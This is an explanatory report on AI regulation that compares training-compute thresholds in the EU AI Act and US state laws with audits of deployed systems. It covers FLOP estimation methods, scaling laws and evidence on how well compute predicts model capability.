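# Auditing AI models in use or regulating by training compute: which target tracks risk

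## What the dispute is about

Some AI laws decide which companies they cover by how much computation was used to train a model. Critics of that approach want regulators to look at what models do in use and the damage that follows. The best-known statement of the disagreement came on 29 September 2024, when California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether the threshold for regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation, or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

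Newsom leaned towards the second option. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so his position only partly supports those who want regulators to respond only to harm that has already happened. Wiener said in a statement that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

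### The terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. People sometimes confuse this total with processor speed, which chip makers advertise in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a developer would need roughly 53,000 of those processors for a week, or about a thousand for a year, to reach it. Real training runs would need more processors or more time, since processors rarely work at their full rated speed.

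Heim and Koessler use "model" to mean the numerical values that training produces (the weights, or parameters) together with the source code. The system is everything around it, such as the interface and the calls to other software. They point out that there is no agreement on the exact boundary between the two. The distinction matters here because training compute is a property of a model, while Newsom asked about the risks of a system, and the same model can be used in a homework helper and in a tool that screens job applicants. A model is deployed once the public, customers or the developer's own staff are using it, so a model used only inside the company can still count as deployed.

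An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anyone can run one, including the company that built the model. An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the party being examined. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto distinguishes between evaluations by the developer, by its contractors and by third parties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group's report, gives freedom from commercial and contractual ties to the developer as one of the main reasons for wanting third parties. A contractor's evaluation falls between a developer's own evaluation and an independent audit, because the developer hires and pays the contractor.

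Capability, risk and harm are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it. Harm is damage that has happened. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it depends on more than the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could help terrorists develop toxins. The same capability serves both uses, and the risk depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Older industries set numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely to a landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no comparable limit yet, and Koessler and her colleagues call current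 estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

An audit can look for harm that has already occurred, such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified applicants because of their race, or for a capability, such as a chatbot explaining how to culture a pathogen when asked. People who call for audits of "actual risks" do not always say which they mean.

### Trigger and test

Regulating AI models takes two decisions. A trigger is the rule that decides which models or companies a law covers, and a test is the examination that decides what a covered company must change or may do. Banking law in the United States keeps the two separate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains the purpose of thresholds with the example of banks that have $250 billion or more in assets, which count as systemically important and get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The threshold is used to identify which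 banks to watch, and meeting it doesn't mean a bank is unsound.

A compute threshold is usually a trigger of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. Koessler and colleagues would likewise use training compute to pick out models for scrutiny, because it is easy to measure but only loosely tied to risk. They would use measured capabilities to determine when a developer must add safety measures. Ideally, estimated risk would determine this, but they think the estimates are currently good enough only to inform the decision.

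Other quantities could do the selecting. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the candidates into four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of development, which includes training compute;
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, such as how many commercial users it has.

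The EU already uses the last kind of threshold for online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users. The group advised against counting employees, because companies like China's DeepSeek have shown that a small developer can build a very influential model.

Once the two decisions are separated, Newsom's question looks less like a choice between alternatives. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols that included testing and outside risk assessment. So it used size to choose the models and then required their risks to be assessed. His complaint about small models still holds, though, because a dangerous model that the size trigger misses is never tested, however good the test is.

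Compute thresholds and audits compete when a law uses one in place of the other. A law that restricted a model purely because of its size would be using compute as a test. Heim and Koessler oppose that as a general rule, but they would allow precautionary restrictions above a threshold if the developer can get them lifted when they prove unnecessary. A law with no threshold, under which regulators examined every model to find the dangerous ones, would be using audits as a trigger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to Newsom from the month after the veto, argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody has reason to fear, and that startups would suffer most.

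The two approaches also compete for staff. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points to a severe shortage of government staff who understand AI, and she wants governments to say openly which risks they assign those staff to. In July 2024, when she wrote, no model in use had reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US executive order of the time. She took this as a sign that the thresholds emphasized future models over auditing the ones people were already using.

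### What it would mean to track risk

Writers on compute thresholds have proposed several lists of criteria for a good target. Heim and Koessler name six useful features of training compute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised California to choose definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, and are clear and flexible. The California working group asked when a quantity first becomes known and whether outsiders can verify it. Most of these criteria can be reduced to five questions that apply to both triggers and tests.

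1. Does it catch the dangerous models? Newsom's small, specialised model is the standard example of a miss. Heim and Koessler concede that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other AI rules to cover part of the gap.

2. Does it spare the harmless ones? This pulls against the previous question, because a lower threshold brings in more dangerous models and more harmless ones together. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, worry about large models for climate research or public health that might carry heavy duties without posing much risk. On the other side, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, count it in favour of compute that training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a threshold leaves academics and small companies alone. How much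 a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Having to notify a regulator is a nuisance, whereas a ban on release could sink a company.

3. Does it act before the harm? A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Evaluation results arrive only once there is a model to evaluate, and the effects on the public only after deployment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws out a practical consequence: it is hard to demand care over training data from a developer who learns after release that the law applies.

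4. Can it be measured? This takes an agreed method and some way for outsiders to check the answer. Drawing on earlier AI policy in New York, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Outsiders can sometimes repeat an evaluation. Checking training compute may mean monitoring the computers a developer uses. Effects on the public are worse still, partly because developers disclose so little about them: in the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on their openness, the average for downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area.

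5. Can it be gamed? The newsletter essay Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the point that a threshold gives developers one more reason to train with less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that less compute generally means a less capable model, so a developer who ducks under the line has usually lowered the risk as well. That holds only if capability falls along with compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways around it, among them distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and spending extra computation while the model is answering. Tests have the same weakness. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on acceptable risk gives a company an incentive to produce low risk estimates.

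### The two positions

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute is currently the best first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They do not claim that it measures risk well. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), as in Heim and Koessler, the threshold identifies potentially dangerous models, which are then examined more closely.

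Critics of compute thresholds argue that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that models far below the thresholds already do harm. Hooker wants more attention to the models people are using now. Frazier and Reddie would start with the setting where a model operates and the data behind it, and have auditors check whether developers' claims about suitable uses are true in practice.

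Some of the disagreement is about which harms matter most. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI harms into six groups: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Compute thresholds mostly target security threats. An article in Transformer defends them as a way to catch "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous capabilities that models did not have in 2024 but might soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. The same article grants that thresholds are a poor tool against racial bias or sexual images made without consent. Frazier and Reddie's list of the most pressing risks begins with bias and unreliability.

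The camps also agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Frazier and Reddie accept compute as a trigger for examining training data and intended uses more closely. Hooker would keep some kind of threshold but adjust it each year to the models released, and she would combine compute with other measures in an index. The California working group concluded that compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work best as an initial filter and should not be used alone. The legislature's next attempt, the narrower SB 53, drew on the group's report. The bill covered developers that both use an extraordinarily high amount of compute and take in more than $500 million a year, according to a committee's summary, *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

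## How a training-compute threshold works

Under a compute threshold, developers themselves estimate how much computation a model's training will take and notify the regulator if the estimate exceeds the number in the law. The European Commission published detailed instructions for doing this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers are free to disagree with the guidelines, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

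### Counting from the model

For most language models, a decent estimate needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

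Take a model with 70 billion parameters that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. Both examples are real models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute used to train AI models, gives the same totals for them.

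The formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, so a small model trained on more data can have a higher total than a larger one. The European Commission's guidelines include a worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another example has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, the 70-billion-parameter model above would exceed the EU threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

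The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that send each token through only part of the network, counting only the parameters active on each token gives a better estimate.

### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also start from the computers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is how many seconds they run, H is the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and U is the share of that peak they achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 processors, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would reach the higher thresholds in a little over three weeks for the EU's and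 almost eight months for the American one.

This method doesn't require knowing the model's design, so it works for unusual architectures. It also works for a cloud company that wants to check a customer's figure.

The Commission accepts either method, or another, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size wouldn't move either Llama total across a threshold, but a model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 operations could actually have taken well over 10^25 to train. All operations count the same regardless of numerical precision, even though processors can do low-precision arithmetic faster.

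Outsiders who have only public information make errors much larger than 30%. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

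### What belongs in the total

Developers use a lot of compute around a training run, and it isn't obvious how much of it should count toward the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An explanatory passage in the Act lists pre-training (the large first run on general data), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples).

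**Synthetic data** is training material that another model has produced. If the data is private, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those spent on samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100, because it had to make 100 to find those 10. If the data is publicly accessible, the operations used to generate it don't count, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this rule would let a developer lower its total by publishing its dataset.

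When developers add up a model's training compute, they can leave out experiments that improved the model only by teaching the researchers something, such as exploratory runs that led to a more efficient training method. Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, don't count either. Excluding tests seems right, because otherwise every safety test would push a model closer to the threshold.

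The developer of a distilled model does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including that trillion, which takes another 7 × 10^23. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24, far below the EU threshold. Counting the larger model's training would raise the total to about 4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because the larger model's training contributes to what the smaller one can do. The best argument for it may be practical, since a developer often cannot know how much compute went into another company's model.

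Unlike the EU, Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning and count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training compute, so it gives no basis for a threshold on the cumulative total. They also found that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a comparable model. Developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

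But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, leaving this work out of the count misses a lot of capability, but including it barely helps because it uses so little compute. Their case for ignoring it would weaken if developers started to use as much compute for later stages of training as for pre-training. Legislators have mostly chosen to count this compute. California's SB 53, for example, also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

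### The laws and their duties

| Rule | Threshold | What else affects coverage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | The developer can contest the classification; the Commission can designate other models under Annex XIII | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents; above the revenue line, also publish and follow a safety framework |
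| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Include an audit duty |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations | No revenue test | Notify the government, report on the security of the model's weights, share red-teaming results |

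The state laws base a developer's duties on both its revenue and the compute used to train its model. A startup that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have some duties, and a company with large revenues would have more for an identical model. In the EU, a developer's revenue does not affect whether its model falls under Article 51.

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more compute than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Commission excludes a system that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and includes a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if that model is competent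 at a wide range of tasks.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 floating-point operations, and that period can start before training does. Companies reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If it isn't, they have to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. Later work by the same developer counts as part of the same model, so a company can't reset the count by calling the result a new version. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore these duties, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

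A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards only help the developer meet its duties. Those duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument.

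### Modified models

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a company takes on a developer's duties, so the European Commission has set another compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on roughly 5 trillion more tokens. That exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

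The European Commission made the limit relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would have treated similar changes differently. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the small number as a benefit, since most companies that adapt a model avoid the duties.

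The rule seems much better at detecting large changes in training than large changes in risk. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would use a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines could still cover such a change, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a small but dangerous modification.

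### Why legislators chose compute

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but still considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach at present, partly because it is convenient. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one figure, so the law can use one threshold where it might have needed two. Developers can also calculate it fairly easily, which matters when many small companies need to check whether the law covers them.

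Heim and Koessler make the fuller case for compute by comparing it with the alternatives. They accept that risk is tracked more closely by direct risk estimates, tests of a model's capabilities, and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in training methods. But they object that all of these are much harder to measure. The number of users is easy to count but, unlike compute, can't be measured before release.

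Compute is also easy to calculate. Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and time, whereas a developer can calculate compute from records it already keeps. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method, but they don't think the details are critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals less than three months of growth. This argument is persuasive for frontier models, which pass a threshold quickly and by a wide margin. It is less persuasive for a company that trains one model close to the threshold, because the treatment of synthetic data could decide whether the law applies.

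Heim and Koessler also claim that outsiders can check how much compute went into training a model. Companies that supply computing power could confirm how much a customer used without learning anything about the model's design. This works for developers that rent computing power. A company that trains in its own data centres has no such supplier, so a regulator would need access to the company's records. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on the sort of estimate that put Qwen-2.5 on the wrong side of the threshold.

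### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, plus 22 more that it thinks are probably below that threshold but can't rule out. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

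These figures are minimums. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true counts in late 2026 must be higher. Epoch also leaves out models that companies have never disclosed and doesn't count versions of the same base model separately. The evidence for individual entries is also limited. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it takes the total directly from the developer's announcement for only one model, Inflection-2.

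Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates past trends in investment, hardware and the number of models that companies release. Its median forecast was about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, the low and high scenarios gave about 10 and 80. Any of these would be a big change for the American laws, because almost no models exceeded the threshold when legislators chose it. Epoch concludes that regulators will either have to cope with many more models or raise their thresholds over time.

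### The dispute over updating the EU threshold

This problem is more pressing in the EU because its threshold is ten times lower. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

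Changing the threshold wouldn't need a new law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and must do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has said that it could change the number, add further thresholds, or both. It has also commissioned research on the question, including a report on training-compute thresholds for the AI Act, one of a series of expert reports from its Joint Research Centre (European Commission, 2025).

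The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The page shows the Act with the Digital Omnibus amendments incorporated, none of which changed Article 51.

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it, so the right direction isn't obvious. It may need to fall because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since more small companies would otherwise exceed it, and evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk would be another. Any change also has a drawback, because companies plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

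The wording of the EU AI Act favours raising the threshold. Under the Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That was a fair guess in 2023 for any model above 10^25 FLOP, but it is a poor guess once the largest training runs use dozens of times as much compute, and Grok-3 had already passed that point in February 2025. Until the Commission changes the number, developers of models well behind the frontier can contest their classification case by case, which creates paperwork for them and takes up time the regulator could spend examining more dangerous models.

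The Commission can also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include capability evaluations, the number of users and the tools a model has access to, and it has said that a model's level of autonomy can be decisive. In principle, this power covers the kind of small but dangerous model that Newsom described, but the Commission doesn't appear to have used it yet. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets, but neither the list nor any designation of a model below 10^25 seems to be public.

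## How well compute predicts capability

A compute threshold identifies dangerous models only if models trained with more compute are also more capable. This is nearly true when one developer trains a family of models in the same way, but much less true across companies and years. The link has weakened further since late 2024 because developers have found ways to improve models while adding little to their counted training compute.

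### Scaling laws

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token, usually on text that the researchers held back from training. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used version:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

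L is the loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. Both fractions shrink as the developer adds parameters and data, but each addition helps less than the last. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the first fraction, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase in parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, so a bigger compute budget lets a developer shrink both fractions. The formula gives a fair estimate of the loss before training starts.

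Regulators don't care about loss. They care about particular skills, such as finding a vulnerability in software, and these are harder to predict. One common method adds a second formula that converts loss into a score on a test:

score = a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L))) + d

This is an S-shaped curve. While the loss is far above L₀, lowering it hardly changes the score. Near L₀, a small reduction raises the score a lot, and after that the curve flattens out. A skill can therefore appear quite suddenly even though the loss fell smoothly. To locate the curve, researchers need results from models whose scores have started to rise, and no such results exist for a skill that no model has shown yet.

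Some skills don't steadily improve with compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite tests on which scores stopped rising while the loss kept improving, and others on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Researchers also disagree about how many sudden jumps in capability are real and how many come from the way they measure performance.

No scaling law shows that a given dangerous skill arrives at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Hooker points out that none of the policies she examined justified its threshold. Heim and Koessler make the weaker claim that lower loss tends to come with greater capability in general. If that tendency is strong enough, compute can serve as a rough filter.

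### The record since 2022

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all the models and 45% among those from major developers.

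Much of the remaining variation in capability depends on who trained the model. Microsoft's models score as if they had about 60 times as much compute as equally large models from small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Models from the same company also vary. After adjusting for release date, the study finds that a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

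Compute matters far more among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to scale 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start of their study period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end. In their regression, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

The frontier result from Mertens and colleagues depends on uncertain inputs, though. They estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^26. If Epoch AI is right and the rest of the regression stays the same, scale accounts for about 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models, rather than the 2.9 they calculated. That is still most of the improvement, and they got similar results after dropping the roughest estimates.

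A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and now lead the field. Epoch AI publishes a dataset that includes them and scores each model on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about eight points on the index.

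| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
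| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

The last three models score within three points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores, but their training compute differs by a factor of 86. Grok 4 is above every threshold now in law, GPT-5 is above only the European one, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is below them all.

Compute figures for closed models are guesses to varying degrees. Epoch's separate list of models above the legal thresholds, for example, puts neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 4 over 10^26. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for compute to rank these three models correctly.

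GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the pattern. Each earlier GPT generation took about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

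Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Pre-training used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, the stage that follows it. In 2024 researchers developed new post-training methods that could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer cuts its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still spends $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

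Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further increases would then require a larger total budget, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5. If so, compute may regain some of its value as a predictor of capability, though starting from a different level of capability per FLOP.

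### What weakens the link

**Algorithmic efficiency.** Developers keep learning to get the same capability from less compute. Some of these gains come from better data. Hooker cites research in which removing duplicates and poor examples from the training set made up for using a smaller model. Other gains come from new architectures. Hooker notes that a prediction made before convolutional networks took over computer vision in 2012 would have been useless afterwards.

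Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency gains shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 per year. The fall was steeper for modest capabilities. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that reached a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied.

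These rates determine how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes 1/log₁₀(r) years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need 10^25:

- after 3.3 years at 2x a year;
- after 2.1 years at 3x;
- after 1.3 years at 6x;
- after ten months at 16x.

The last rate is high but plausible, because catching up with an existing model can be faster than the industry's average progress. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. A single pair can't establish a yearly rate, because DeepSeek may already have been the more efficient developer in February. The explanation makes little difference to a regulator, since either way a model trained with less compute than the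 EU's threshold had this capability by May.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which added about 6% to the model's training compute and raised its ECI score by almost seven points. GPT-4.5 scored about twelve points more than GPT-4, but it used 18 times the compute and benefited from two more years of research. This comparison slightly overstates the gain from reinforcement learning, because R1 also does more computation for each answer. The EU and California count this training towards their thresholds, but that hardly helps when 6% more compute can raise capability this much.

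Inference compute is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can use more of it by reasoning at greater length, or by producing many answers from which a program picks the best or the most common. Game-playing systems used extra inference compute long before language models did. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go much better when it searched through possible moves than when it played the first move its network suggested. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in language models where each multiplication of inference compute by a fixed factor adds a roughly constant amount to accuracy.

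In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 100. A user willing to pay for the extra inference can therefore make a model as capable as a much larger one. Because the user pays for it with every answer, this approach is feasible for solving a few hard problems but poorly suited to serving millions of people. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American executive order counted inference compute.

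**Distillation.** When DeepSeek published R1, it also released small models trained on R1's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. This estimate overlaps with the efficiency estimates above, because Mertens and colleagues count access to a good teacher model as part of a company's advantage. Someone must train the teacher first, so distillation better explains how capabilities spread than how they first arise.

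A developer can connect a finished model to a search engine or a database, let it run code, or have several models work together. Hooker notes that these additions take little or no training compute but can greatly change what the system can do. Search gives a model current information, which she thinks matters especially for biology and cybersecurity. A longer context window lets a model take in more text at once, so a user can supply whole books that were not in its training data. Customers can often add tools after the developer has finished counting training compute.

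### Hooker's objection

Hooker concludes that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. Her main evidence is a public leaderboard of open-weight models. In about two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%, and these small models overtook more and more large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

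The comparison is weaker than it looks because Hooker's chart measures model size in parameters, while thresholds are set in compute. Developers now train small models on far more data than they used to. By Epoch AI's figures, training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as BLOOM 176B. Some of the small models in her chart may have beaten larger ones because they were trained with more compute.

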